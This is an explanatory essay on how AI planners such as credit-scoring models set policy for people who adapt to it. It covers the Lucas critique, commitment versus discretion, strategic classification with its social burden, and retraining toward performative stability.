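# AI systems that set policy for people who learn and respond: fixed rules, retraining and prediction of the response

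## How a policy changes the people it is meant for

Governments, banks and firms set policies for large numbers of people, such as tax schedules, loan cutoffs and rules for changing interest rates. They usually choose a policy by studying how people behaved in the past. But people learn what a new policy rewards, and some change what they do, so the policy can end up suited to how people used to behave. Economists have argued since the 1970s over how to handle this. Machine-learning researchers took up the same problem in 2020 under the name performative prediction, because AI systems now make many of these decisions and then learn from data that their decisions helped produce.

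### A lender and its borrowers

Phone-based lending in Kenya is a simple case. A borrower installs an app that records calls, texts, movements and social-media use. A machine-learning model turns this record into a credit score, which the lender uses to decide on the loan. *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) cites an estimate that 27% of Kenyan adults had such a loan outstanding at the time of its experiment there.

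Borrowers work out which habits raise their limits. Björkegren and colleagues retell the case of a fraudster who spent several months using 30 SIM cards to study a lender's approvals, then took $30,000 in a single day and vanished. Ordinary customers respond in much milder ways. In a survey in Kenya and Tanzania, people listed the hope of a larger digital loan among their top five reasons for keeping savings in a mobile-money account. In *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation*, an earlier version of the same study, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2023) report that several lenders cut back their lending after such manipulation. Such cutbacks presumably hurt honest applicants too.

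Here, the lender's AI system is the *planner*, its scoring rule is the *policy* and its borrowers are the *population*. The same terms apply to a central bank, its interest-rate rule and the firms that set prices under it. *Gaming* means changing what the planner measures, or how it learns, to get a better decision without changing what matters to the planner. A borrower who sends fifty pointless texts to raise her score is gaming, because the texts don't make her a safer customer. Paying off an old debt also raises her score, but it isn't gaming because it does make her safer to lend to.

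Some phone habits are far easier to fake than others. For *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) built an app, recruited 1,557 people in Nairobi and paid them to change one phone habit at a time, at rates such as 3 shillings for each evening text. From the size of the changes, they estimated how hard each habit was to shift. They report in the online appendix that sending texts was the easiest habit to change, and that making calls was roughly fourteen times as hard on their scale. People can therefore easily manipulate a score that relies on text counts.

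The trick a borrower uses depends on what the lender looks at. In *Data Regulation in Credit Markets*, a borrower switches to an Apple device before applying, because lenders associate Apple users with higher incomes and fewer defaults. A more recent trick is to have a chatbot rewrite the loan description. For *Writing Quality and Soft Information in the GenAI Age*, researchers had ChatGPT rewrite old loan descriptions from the lending site Prosper as a borrower might. Beyond credit, *Strategic Feature Selection* finds the same incentive wherever a prediction rule is used to allocate welfare, benefits or payments to health insurers.

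The harm from all this is hard to measure from outside, because a lender sees the score but not the intention behind it. *Credit Score Doctors* (2020) provides some indirect evidence from home purchases. Borrowers were more likely to buy a house after their credit score had crossed a cutoff into a higher band, and buyers who had crossed a cutoff fell behind on their accounts within four years more often than buyers whose scores had stayed in one band. The comparison cannot show whether they had raised their scores on purpose or simply had a good few months, but in either case a lender who took the new scores at face value would have underestimated the risk.

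### The Lucas critique

Macroeconomists met this problem on a larger scale. In historical data, unemployment tended to be low when prices and wages rose quickly, a pattern called the Phillips curve. By the 1960s many economists thought a government could use the curve to choose a little more inflation in exchange for more jobs.

Later models gave the pattern a different reading. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, use this version:

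unemployment = natural rate + λ × (expected inflation − actual inflation)

The natural rate is the level of unemployment when inflation matches what people expect, and λ is a positive number. Suppose the natural rate is 5%, λ is one half and people expect inflation of 2%. If inflation is actually 4%, unemployment falls to 4%. A government that notices this may decide to run 4% inflation every year. People then come to expect 4%, the term in brackets returns to zero, and unemployment goes back to 5% while inflation stays at 4%.

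In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), the economist Robert Lucas explained why surprise inflation raises output. A seller whose own price rises does not know whether demand for the product has grown or all prices are going up, so the seller guesses somewhere between the two and produces a bit more. When sellers everywhere do this, total output rises with inflation, and an economist will find a steady relation between them over some years of data. The relation lasts only as long as inflation keeps behaving as sellers expect. If the government raises the average rate, sellers build the higher rate into their guesses. If policy makes the price level more erratic, sellers pay less attention to any one price rise, so even surprise inflation raises output less.

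The *Lucas critique* is the general form of this argument. Patterns in economic data come from people's decision rules, which depend on the policy people live under, so a pattern estimated under one policy may not hold when the policy changes. Lucas granted that the forecasting models of his day predicted the next few quarters well, but argued that this success was no evidence about what would happen under a different policy. In much the same way, a model's excellent record on last year's borrowers does not show how borrowers will behave once the lender adopts a new rule.

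Björkegren and colleagues state Goodhart's law as the warning that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The Lucas critique also applies where there is no target, because a change of policy can alter any behaviour that depended on the old policy, including behaviour that nobody was scoring.

The evidence from the Phillips curve is mixed on how far, and how fast, a change of policy breaks existing patterns. *The Phillips Curve and the Lucas Critique*, by Alogoskoufis and Smith, examined annual data up to 1987, starting in 1857 for Britain and 1892 for the United States. Its wage equations shifted substantially when the behaviour of inflation changed, above all when the gold standard ended in 1914 and when the Bretton Woods system of fixed exchange rates collapsed in the late 1960s. Blanchard's *The Lucas Critique and the Volcker Deflation* studied a sharper change,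 the US Federal Reserve's turn against inflation in October 1979. It found little direct effect on the Phillips curve until at least 1982, but a substantial one on the relation between short-term and long-term interest rates. One change of policy can therefore disrupt one relation and leave another nearly intact for two years or more, so a planner cannot assume that every pattern in its data will break or that any particular one will survive.

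### Moving first

A planner that expects people to respond can set policy by commitment or by discretion. *Commitment* means fixing a policy in advance and keeping to it after people have responded. *Discretion* means choosing whatever policy looks best at each date, taking people's expectations and past responses as given.

Game theorists describe this situation with two players, a *leader* who moves first and a *follower* who sees that move and responds. The follower's *best response* is the action that is best for the follower, given the leader's move. The *Stackelberg value*, named after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, is the most the leader can get by committing to a strategy when the follower plays a best response.

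In an example from Kydland and Prescott, a government would rather that nobody built houses on a flood plain, but once houses stand there, it would rather pay for dams than let the houses flood. The table below illustrates this with invented numbers, giving the government's payoff first and the households' second.

| | Households build elsewhere | Households build on the flood plain |
|---|---|---|
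| **Government builds no dams** | 4, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Government builds dams** | 2, 2 | 1, 3 |

If the government can bind itself to build no dams, households would get 0 on the plain and 2 elsewhere, so they settle elsewhere and no house floods. The government gets 4, its Stackelberg value. Under discretion, the government decides after the houses are built. Households foresee that it will then build the dams, because it will prefer 1 to 0, so they settle on the plain and get 3, while the government gets 1. Announcing "no dams" beforehand makes no difference if everyone expects the government to reconsider later. Economists call this time inconsistency: the plan that is best today is no longer best when the time comes to carry it out. In this game, the government gets three points more with commitment than under discretion.

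### The same problem in machine learning

*Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) traces the worry that predictions can disturb what they predict to the economist Oskar Morgenstern. He argued in 1928 that an authoritative economic forecast would change the activity it described and so invalidate itself. Standard machine learning theory could not represent this effect because it treated the source of the data as fixed.

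The newer theory lets the data depend on the model. Write θ for the policy, for instance the weights in a credit score. The *distribution map* D(θ) is the function from the policy in force to the data that people then produce. Let z be one record from those data, such as a borrower's phone habits and whether she repaid, and let loss(z; θ) be the penalty for the model's error on that record. The *performative risk* of θ is its expected loss on the data that its own deployment produces:

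PR(θ) = E[loss(z; θ)], with z ~ D(θ)

The policy appears twice in this formula, once in the loss and once in the data. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out that a planner can therefore do well in two ways, which they call learning and steering. Learning means predicting people better as they are now, and steering means moving them towards behaviour that is easier to predict.

A planner can't say anything definite about D(θ) without a model of how people respond. Mendler-Dünner and Zrnic (2024), in *Introduction to Performative Prediction*, and Björkegren and colleagues both use a simple one, in which people weigh the reward for changing a habit against the trouble of changing it, which grows with the square of the change. For example, someone who normally sends 20 texts a week might face a rule that pays 3 shillings per text. If the trouble of sending e extra texts is equivalent to losing 0.05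 × e² shillings, her best response is to send 30 extra, because beyond that point the trouble of one more text outweighs the 3 shillings it earns.

If every borrower added exactly 30 texts, the lender could subtract 30 from each count and lose no information. Gaming makes predictions worse when people differ in how much they do it, because a high count may then mean either a good customer or a skilled gamer. In the Kenyan experiment these differences were large, and people who called themselves tech-savvy found their habits easier to shift. Björkegren and colleagues also ran a simulation in which a random half of the population could game ten times as easily as the rest, with numbers chosen to make gaming matter a great deal. An ordinary regression had a squared error of 0.25 on its training data. Its error once people responded to it, called its performative risk, was about 4,198, which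 could not have been predicted from the training data.

*Regret* measures the loss from finding a good policy by trial. It is the total by which a series of choices did worse than the best single choice kept throughout. If three models in turn bring losses of 5, 4 and 3, and the best fixed model would have brought 2 each time, regret is 3 + 2 + 1 = 6. Definitions differ in how they treat people's responses to that best choice. Mendler-Dünner and Zrnic compare each deployed model with the one whose performative risk is lowest, so their benchmark includes how people would have responded to that model. The usual definition for learning in repeated games assumes that the other side's moves would have stayed the same. Under the usual definition, a learner can therefore have little regret and still have missed a policy that would have drawn a much better response.

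### The policy in force and the policy people expect

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe the basic distribution map as stateless, meaning that deploying the same model again, at any date, leads to the same data. The map assumes that people react only to the policy in force. That assumption is reasonable for a borrower who sends more texts this week because this week's score counts them. Researchers have extended the map in various ways, but most of the theory starts from this basic version.

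In the flood plain, by contrast, households build before there are any dams because they expect dams later. Predicting their current behaviour from the current policy would therefore give the wrong answer. Kydland and Prescott's argument rests on this kind of response to expected policy. It requires only that people have some idea of how the policymaker's choices change with conditions, as when they expect tax cuts in a recession, rather than perfect foresight.

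Lucas calculated how much the difference can matter, using a tax credit for firms that buy equipment. If firms believe the credit is permanent, it acts as a price cut. If they believe it will end next year, they also have a reason to buy now, because a machine bought at a discount today will be worth its full price once the discount ends. With a 14% cost of capital and 15% yearly depreciation, Lucas found that a credit that repeatedly comes and goes changes the amount of capital firms want about seven times as much as a permanent one. In a case he thought more realistic, with the credit off for five years on average and then on for one, the ratio was about 4.5. The credit is the same size in every case, and only firms' beliefs about next year differ. A planner that had learned how firms respond to a permanent credit would badly mispredict their response to a temporary one, however much data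 it had.

These ideas lead to three answers to the problem. The planner can commit to a fixed rule, so that people have no reason to act on the hope that it will change. It can keep retraining the model on what people do under the current version, expecting model and behaviour to settle at a performatively stable point, where further retraining changes nothing. Or it can predict how people would respond to each policy it could adopt, and deploy the performatively optimal one, which has the lowest performative risk.

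## The case for committing to a fixed rule

Economists recommended fixed rules long before the 1970s, often because they distrusted policymakers. *Rules vs. Discretion*, an article from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, describes some of the older arguments. Henry Simons argued in the 1930s that monetary rules make prices more predictable, which helps firms and households plan. Milton Friedman argued that policymakers have poor information and crude tools, so even well-meant attempts to smooth out booms and slumps could make them worse. Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan suspected that a central bank not bound by a rule would cause too much inflation because it profits from creating money.

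Friedman's concern would weaken if the planner knew more, and Brennan and Buchanan's would weaken if it had better motives, so a capable and well-meaning AI system might seem to answer both. Kydland and Prescott's argument is harder to answer. They found that discretion produced a worse result than a rule even assuming that society agrees on an objective, that the planner pursues it, and that the planner knows the size and timing of the effects of its actions.

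### Why good intentions are not enough

Suppose there are two dates. At date 1, people make a decision x₁, such as where to build a house. At date 2, the planner sets a policy p₂, such as whether to build dams, and people then make a further decision x₂. Social welfare S depends on all three. People at date 1 try to predict p₂, so x₁ depends on p₂ even though x₁ is chosen first.

A planner that chooses p₂ at date 2 treats x₁ as settled. It adjusts the policy until a small further change would do no good:

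∂S/∂p₂ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂p₂) = 0

The first term is the direct effect of the policy on welfare, and the second is its effect through people's later decision. A planner that binds itself at date 1 has something more to count, because its choice of p₂ also changes x₁:

∂S/∂p₂ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂p₂) + (∂x₁/∂p₂) × [∂S/∂x₁ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂x₁)] = 0

The two conditions give the same policy only if the added term is zero. This happens if people at date 1 ignore future policy, or if a small change in what they do at date 1 would not affect welfare.

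On the flood plain, x₁ is the number of houses and p₂ is the decision about dams. The added term represents the effect of a binding refusal to build dams, which would keep people off the plain. A planner who decides after the houses are built has no reason to count that effect. The same reasoning would favor cancelling a patent once the invention exists, since society would gain by letting everybody copy it. Kydland and Prescott note that few people would seriously propose this, because the effect on future inventors is so obvious.

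Households and government want somewhat different things in the flood plain game, but the same problem can arise when their aims match. *Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's Contribution to Dynamic Macroeconomics* (2004), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' background paper for their Nobel prize, describes a government that must raise a fixed sum from taxes on wages and on savings. All citizens are alike, and the government wants only what is best for them. If it can fix both tax rates before people save, it spreads the burden between the two. If it sets the rates afterwards, existing savings can't shrink in response, so the least harmful choice is to take all the income from savings before taxing wages at all. People expect this and save nothing. The government then has to raise the whole sum from wages, which leaves everyone worse off than if it had fixed both rates in advance.

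This happens because no single saver can affect the tax rate. Someone who saved anyway would lose the proceeds and barely lower anyone's wage tax, including her own. An AI planner with exactly the public's values and a perfect model of the economy would face the same problem if it set taxes afresh each year and people knew it did.

More foresight would not fix discretionary policy. Kydland and Prescott write that the reason to withhold discretion from policymakers is "not that they are stupid or evil". The discretionary planner in their analysis already weighs the effect of each decision on the entire future, but it leaves out the effect on decisions that people have already made in expectation of its choice.

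Kydland and Prescott also simulated a planner that keeps updating its model, a government that varies an investment tax credit to steady the economy. Economists estimate how firms invest, and the government picks the policy that would be best if firms kept investing the same way. Firms adapt, the economists re-estimate, and the government picks again. In most cases this process settled on a rule, but Kydland and Prescott could always find another that did better, typically by a substantial amount. In one example, performance improved in the first two rounds but declined after the third, and the final policy was clearly worse than never varying the credit. In another, the process never settled, and the swings in the economy grew with each round.

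Chatelain and Ralf (2020), in *How Macroeconomists Lost Control of Stabilization Policy*, a history of this debate, think that Kydland and Prescott's 1977 paper claimed too much. They point out that the planner in its tax-credit simulation assumes that behaviour will stay as it is, which is the mistake Lucas described and is separate from time inconsistency. They also argue that economists came to reject policies that respond to events, and changed their minds only after the success of the Taylor rule of 1993, a formula for adjusting interest rates as inflation and output change. The criticism seems fair, but it weakens the paper's rhetoric more than its central argument. The better rules that Kydland and Prescott found in their simulation also responded to the state of the economy. They argue against choosing the policy again at each date, and a planner can avoid doing that by committing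 in advance to a formula that responds to events.

### Rigid rules, flexible rules and discretion

The importance of a rule's ability to react depends on how often unexpected events occur. *A Positive Theory of Monetary Policy in a Natural-Rate Model* (Barro and Gordon, 1981) develops the inflation example into a model that can be used to estimate this importance. The policymaker in the model shares the public's preferences, and wants unemployment below its natural rate because income taxes and unemployment benefits leave employment lower than is efficient.

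A simplified variant uses two equations:

loss = π² + λ(y − k)²

y = π − πᵉ + s

Here π is inflation and πᵉ is the inflation people expected. Output, y, is measured from its normal level, and k is how far above normal the planner and the public would like it to be. The weight on output is λ, which in the Phillips curve earlier stood for a slope. The shock s is zero on average and has variance σ². People form their expectations first, then the shock arrives, and then the planner sees it and chooses π. (In Barro and Gordon's original the policymaker acts before it sees the shock.)

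Suppose that λ and k are both 1 and there is no shock. If people expect zero inflation, the planner's best choice is ½, because the first bit of inflation does almost no harm and brings output closer to the target. People who foresee this will expect ½, and then the planner's best choice is ¾. The sequence converges to 1, where the harm from slightly more inflation would equal the benefit. At that point inflation no longer surprises anyone, so output is back at its normal level, but inflation is 1 instead of zero.

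The general case under discretion works the same way. Taking πᵉ and s as given, the planner minimizes the loss by choosing

π = λ(πᵉ + k − s)/(1 + λ)

People know this formula and that s is zero on average, so they expect πᵉ = λ(πᵉ + k)/(1 + λ), which gives πᵉ = λk. Substituting this into the formula gives π = λk − λs/(1 + λ) and y = s/(1 + λ). The planner usefully offsets part of every shock but also adds a constant λk of inflation, which has no benefit. The expected loss is λ(1 + λ)k² + λσ²/(1 + λ).

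If the planner commits to zero inflation whatever happens, people expect zero inflation, output moves one for one with the shock, and the expected loss is λ(k² + σ²). A better commitment is the contingent rule π = −λs/(1 + λ), which offsets shocks by the same amount as discretion does but omits discretion's constant term. People again expect zero inflation, and the expected loss is λk² + λσ²/(1 + λ). The table gives the three results, with numbers for λ = k = 1.

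| Policy | Expected loss | Small shocks (σ² = 1) | Large shocks (σ² = 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discretion | λ(1 + λ)k² + λσ²/(1 + λ) | 2.5 | 4 |
| Rigid rule, π = 0 | λ(k² + σ²) | 2 | 5 |
| Contingent rule | λk² + λσ²/(1 + λ) | 1.5 | 3 |

The rigid rule beats discretion when σ² is less than (1 + λ)k², which equals 2 here. Above that, ignoring shocks does more harm than the extra inflation under discretion. The contingent rule beats discretion by λ²k² however large the shocks are. So the model supports commitment in general, but it supports a rigid rule only when shocks are fairly small.

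Under discretion, a planner that puts a larger weight λ on output produces more inflation, since the constant is λk, and average output is no higher. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences notes the same result for policymakers who care a great deal about unemployment. In this model, a planner that cares more about people's jobs leaves those people worse off, unless it can bind itself to a rule.

The result also depends on k, which is zero if the planner is content with normal output. The constant then disappears, and discretion does as well as the contingent rule. In this one-period model, a central bank can therefore remove the problem by aiming only for normal output. Chatelain and Ralf stress, however, that the inflation bias here is distinct from time inconsistency in models that run over many periods. In some of those later models, according to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences,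 credibility problems remain without any general inflation bias, because a bank can bring down a temporary burst of inflation with less lost output if people believe its promises about later years.

A contingent rule has to specify its responses in advance, but the economists Halac and Yared observe that a fiscal constitution can't prescribe a policy for every possible shock, so some discretion may be best. In their model, only the government sees the shock. That would be a problem for the contingent rule above, because a planner that wanted extra output could report a slump that had not happened and use it to justify inflation.

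Kydland and Prescott preferred rules simple enough for the public to notice any departure from them, and suggested that changes might take effect only after a two-year delay. But simple rules do badly when shocks are large. An AI planner could in principle follow a published program with thousands of contingencies. This would ease the drafting problem, but the program would be harder for the public to check, and someone would still have to measure the shocks honestly. Economists have also looked for arrangements between a rigid rule and full discretion, such as delegation, escape clauses and reputation. Barro and Gordon (1983) found in *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy* that reputation could partly replace a formal rule.

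### Setting a cutoff that allows for gaming

In machine learning, the case for commitment takes a different form because people are responding to a rule already in force. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) describes a game between a "Jury", which publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting people, and a "Contestant", who sees the rule and may change his features before the Jury applies it. In the paper's opening example, a school finds in its data that pupils from homes with many books do well. If the school used the number of books to decide admissions, parents could fill the attic with unread books.

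The Contestant changes his features when acceptance is worth more to him than the effort or money the change takes. The Jury wants to judge people by their original features. Because it knows what each change takes, it can work out who would pass under each rule and publish the rule that makes the fewest mistakes. This is the leader's problem in a Stackelberg game. The Jury has to publish its rule first and keep it, because people will change their features to meet a standard only if they expect it to still apply when they are judged.

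A loan cutoff shows how the designer allows for gaming. Suppose that applicants whose honest score is 600 or more are good risks, that a loan is worth 1 to every applicant, and that raising one's score costs 0.02 a point without making one any safer to lend to. Applicants will then raise their scores by up to 50 points if that gets them a loan. If the lender sets the cutoff at 600, everyone from 550 upwards gets a loan. If it commits to 650, an applicant at 600 will still raise their score to reach it, because the cost is 50 × 0.02 = 1, which is what the loan is worth. An applicant at 590 would have to spend 1.2, so they don't try. The lender now approves the same people it would have approved if nobody could game the score.

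Hardt and colleagues prove that a shifted cutoff of this sort is the best possible rule for a class of costs called separable. Roughly, each set of features has a value on a single scale, moving to a higher value costs the difference, and moving to a lower one is free. The designer then only has to search that scale for the best cutoff, which is quick even with many features. Real costs often don't fit this form. *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification*, a later generalization, objects that under separable costs, moving between any two sets of features is free in at least one direction.

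That paper (2020) calls the assumption unrealistic. For example, a borrower may find it a nuisance to swap one phone habit for another, and also to swap back.

Hardt and colleagues show that, for general cost functions, even getting close to the best rule is NP-hard, so no fast method works in all cases unless P = NP. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) starts from this result and studies more modest targets, such as rules that no small change would improve.

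Hardt and colleagues also tried their method on 7,076 short reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, half of them spam. They assigned rough costs to changing 15 features. For instance, a spammer can change the number of words freely but loses business by removing a link. Their classifier beat a standard one once there was even a small amount of gaming, including when the assumed costs were wrong. Because the gaming was simulated, the test shows that the method can tolerate errors about costs, but not that real spammers would respond as the model assumes.

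### What honest applicants pay

A drawback of the 650 cutoff is that an applicant with an honest score of 610, who was always a good risk, must now spend 0.8 to pass. In *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018) define the *social burden* as the least that a qualified person would have to spend to pass, averaged over all qualified people. The next table gives the social burden for the loan example, with applicants spread evenly over scores from 500 to 700.

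| Cutoff | Unqualified applicants who pass | Qualified applicants who must pay | Social burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 550 to 599 | none | 0 |
| 625 | 575 to 599 | 600 to 624 | 0.06 |
| 650 | none | 600 to 649 | 0.25 |

Milli and colleagues prove that this pattern holds whenever looking like a better risk always takes more effort or money. Any cutoff more accurate than the naive one also imposes a larger burden, and the most accurate cutoff imposes the largest burden of any worth considering. They suggest that planners should often choose a cutoff between the two. After a disaster, for example, an aid agency loses scarce supplies to people who game its rule, but the people who really need help may be the least able to prove it.

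Discretion can be better for honest borrowers here. At a cutoff of 625, half of the applicants who just manage to reach it are qualified, so a lender that takes their behaviour as given has no reason to raise the cutoff further. Milli and colleagues show that there is a range of such cutoffs, of which the committed cutoff is the highest. In the tax and inflation examples, commitment serves the public because the planner's objective is public welfare. The lender's objective is accuracy, which commitment improves partly at the expense of honest borrowers. These borrowers may still prefer a committed lender to one that loses money and stops lending, as some lenders in the Kenyan market did in part, but the model doesn't include such a lender.

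The burden also falls unevenly. Suppose applicants in a second group have the same honest scores but pay 0.04 a point, perhaps because they have less spare money or worse information, so they can afford only 25 extra points. At a cutoff of 650, qualified members of this group with scores from 600 to 624 get no loan, and the group's social burden is 0.5, twice that of the first group. The gap between the groups grows as the cutoff rises.

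Milli and colleagues illustrate a related disadvantage with 301,536 US credit scores. Among borrowers who repaid, black borrowers tended to have lower scores than white borrowers. At every cost per point the researchers tried, a higher cutoff widened the gap in burden. The scores and repayments were real, but the costs were assumed.

Such comparisons depend on how burden is measured. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020) counts only the effort that qualified people actually make. By that measure, the burden would be 0.125 for the second group in the example and 0.25 for the first, so the disadvantaged group would seem better off because some of its members had given up. Familiar fairness tests can miss the problem too, since two groups' qualified members can pass at equal rates and still face very different burdens (*Revisiting (Un)Fairness in Recourse by Minimizing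 Worst-Case Social Burden*, 2025). Within a single group, *Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification* (2026) shows that any fixed cutoff violates fairness between individuals, since someone just below it must make an effort to get what a nearly identical person gets without any.

*Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* (Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt, 2021), one of several replies to the objection, traces the harshness of the committed cutoff to the assumption that everyone knows the rule and responds perfectly. If that were true, scores would pile up at the cutoff and leave a gap just below it. US credit scores from 2003 show no such jump at 620, a common cutoff for the best loan rates. This evidence is only suggestive, because lenders also use other information and different cutoffs, which would blur a jump. Near-perfect responses do occur where people know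 the rule and control the result. New York's school exit exams showed jumps at the pass marks while teachers could nudge their own pupils' scores, and the jumps disappeared after grading reforms.

Jagadeesan and colleagues propose a model in which each person aims at a slightly mistaken version of the rule. The best cutoff is then lower than it would be if people responded perfectly, and so is the burden on honest applicants. A lender that used this model would still have to estimate correctly how mistaken people are. If applicants responded perfectly, the lower cutoff would let in unqualified ones.

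Other work treats the burden as something a designer can control. *Strategic Classification Made Practical* (2021) adds a term to the training objective that lets the designer trade accuracy against social effects. The trade-off may also be less strict than the theorem suggests. In *Ambiguous Strategic Classification* (2026), which compared many models trained on real data, the burden tended to be highest at middling accuracy and was consistently lower for the most accurate models, though the pattern was noisy. This is compatible with the result from Milli and colleagues, who compare cutoffs on a single scale that already ranks people correctly. But it suggests that a lender with a poor model may be able to improve its accuracy and reduce the burden together by finding a better model before it raises the cutoff.

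Another option is to stop rewarding the features that people can fake. Qian and Yu (2026), in *Screening AI-equipped applicants*, study an employer that commits to a hiring rule when generative AI has made polished applications easy to produce. The employer sees credentials and work history, and can also ask for material such as cover letters, which applicants can inflate with effort. Some can do this far more easily than others. The best rule in their model maximizes the value of the hires minus the effort applicants put into inflating their material. As differences in the ability to inflate grow, this rule gets closer to selecting the same people as one that ignores the letters. The letters can still improve the outcome when the differences are large, but by less and less as they grow. Under some further technical conditions, a simple two-track rule captures nearly all of that shrinking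 gain. The employer admits people with strong records directly and lets some of the others qualify through a demanding application.

The result assumes that, among people with equal records, skill at inflating an application is unrelated to skill at the job. Qian and Yu acknowledge evidence that AI helps weaker writers most, which would make that assumption less plausible. They also examine an employer that cares only about whom it hires. In one case, it can do equally well with a rule that requires no letters and with one that makes applicants spend nearly the full value of the job on them. Both rules lead to the same hires, so the employer's objective gives it no reason to prefer the rule without letters.

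## The case for retraining as people respond

The lender that moved its cutoff to 650 had to know what a loan was worth to its applicants and what it took them to gain each extra point, and few planners know such things. When a model's predictions get worse, the usual remedy is to refit it on newer data, whatever caused the change. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in the paper that introduced performative prediction, note that practitioners tend to see this as a game of cat and mouse. They argue that repeated retraining can settle by itself on a model that further retraining would not change, and they work out when this happens.

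Their formal version of retraining is *repeated risk minimization*. The planner deploys a model, collects the data that people produce under it, and fits the next model to those data:

next θ = the θ that minimizes E[loss(z; θ)], with z ~ D(current θ)

At each retraining step, the planner chooses the model that best fits how people behaved under the current one, ignoring how they would behave under the next. A model is *performatively stable* if this step returns the same model. No other model then fits the data it produced any better, so the planner has no reason to replace it.

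Retraining requires no theory of how people respond, and a planner can tell when it has produced a stable model. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) points out that checking stability takes only the data from the model's own deployment. To check that a model has the lowest performative risk, the planner would also have to know what people would do under every other model.

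### Why retraining can settle down

Perdomo and colleagues give the example of a bank that charges more interest to borrowers it expects to default, and the higher interest makes them more likely to default. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the share of a group that defaults is 4% plus half of the bank's forecast. The bank first forecasts 4%, and 6% default. It retrains and forecasts 6%, and 7% default. The next forecasts are 7%, 7.5% and 7.75%, and they approach 8%. A forecast of 8% is stable because 8% of the group then defaults, so retraining doesn't change the forecast.

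The forecasts settle because each error is half the one before. If the default rate rose by 1.2 points for each point the forecast rose, every refit would raise the forecast by more than the last one.

Perdomo and colleagues prove a general version of this, using three quantities. The *sensitivity* ε measures how strongly people respond: if two models are a distance of 1 apart, the data they produce are at most ε apart. (The distance between two sets of data here is the earth mover's distance, roughly how far one would have to shift the records, on average, to turn one set into the other.) The *smoothness* β limits how much the slope of the loss can change when a record or the model changes by one unit. The *strong convexity* γ is the least amount by which the loss curves upwards around its minimum. A strongly curved loss has a sharply defined best model, while a nearly flat one has many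 models that are almost equally good. The three combine into one number:

ρ = εβ/γ

Suppose two planners deploy models a distance of 1 apart, and both then retrain. Their data differ by at most ε, so the slope of the expected loss, measured at the same model, differs between them by at most εβ. Because the slope rises by at least γ for each unit of distance, a move of at most εβ/γ cancels that difference, and the two new models are at most ρ = εβ/γ apart. If ρ is below 1, retraining is a *contraction*, meaning that it always brings two different models closer together. Repeating it leads to the same stable model from any starting point.

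In the bank's case ρ is 0.5, so ten rounds of retraining reduce the initial error about a thousandfold. With ρ at 0.9, the same reduction takes 66 rounds.

Each assumption matters. If the loss is linear in θ, with no curvature, the best model always lies at one end of the permitted range. Perdomo and colleagues show that even a very weak response can then make retraining move the model from one end to the other every round. A common way to add curvature is to penalize large weights, and a heavy enough penalty will bring ρ below 1. But *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* warns that this can eliminate the solutions worth finding. For example, a credit score with all its weights pushed towards zero may be very stable, but it barely distinguishes between borrowers.

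Including older data in retraining can help a little. In *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues (2024) prove that the convergence rate of Perdomo and colleagues is the best that anyone can guarantee for retraining on the latest data alone. They also show that, in a related theory where people respond to a model's predictions instead of its parameters, retraining on the average of the last two datasets raises the limit on a ratio similar to ρ from 1 to about 1.15 in the most favourable case.

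Another advantage of retraining over a fixed rule is that it can adapt when people change for reasons unrelated to the planner. A recession, for example, changes who can repay a loan, whatever the credit score rewards. *Partially Performative Prediction* (Lee and Zrnic, 2026) models the data as a mixture of a part that responds to the model and a part that drifts by itself. Retraining follows slow drift well, but not quick and unpredictable changes in outside conditions. The drifting part also weakens the feedback, so if half of the data never responds to the model, retraining can tolerate a response in the other half twice as strong as it could if all the data responded.

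### A simulated lender

Perdomo and colleagues tested retraining in a simulation built on 18,357 real credit records, about 45% of which were defaults. The lender used logistic regression on ten features. Borrowers could change three of them: how much of their credit they used, how many credit lines they had open and how many real-estate loans they held. They changed each in proportion to its weight in the lender's model, and ε set the size of the changes. These changes did not affect their chance of default, so all of them were gaming.

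The lender's model settled within a few rounds when ε was small but never settled when ε was large. In a version with only two features, retraining at low ε reached a stable model close to the one with the lowest performative risk, while at high ε the model swung back and forth.

The theorem covers only a small part of this range. In the simulation γ was about 0.054 and β at least 2, so the guarantee requires ε to be below about 0.027. A borrower facing a weight of 1 would then move a feature by less than 3% of its standard deviation. Only one of the values tested, 0.01, met the condition. Retraining can still work well outside the guaranteed range. A version that adjusts the model by a single small step each round settled at small values of ε, although none of them met that method's stricter condition. Because the borrowers' behaviour was simulated, the experiment shows what retraining does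 if people respond smoothly, but not whether they do.

### When the response jumps

In another example from the same paper, retraining never converges. The model is a single number θ between 0 and 1, and the loss is the squared difference between θ and the outcome. The outcome is 0 if θ is above ½ and 1 otherwise. A planner that starts with θ = 1 gets the outcome 0 and refits to θ = 0. The outcome is then 1, so it refits to θ = 1, and the cycle repeats forever. No stable model exists, because the best fit to the resulting data is 0 when θ is above ½ and 1 otherwise.

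This can happen wherever people act on a cutoff. Suppose that θ is a pupil's predicted chance of graduating, that schools help every pupil for whom θ is ½ or less, and that pupils graduate if and only if they get help. If the model predicts that everyone will graduate, the schools help nobody and everyone drops out. The refitted model then predicts that everyone will drop out, so the schools help everyone and everyone graduates.

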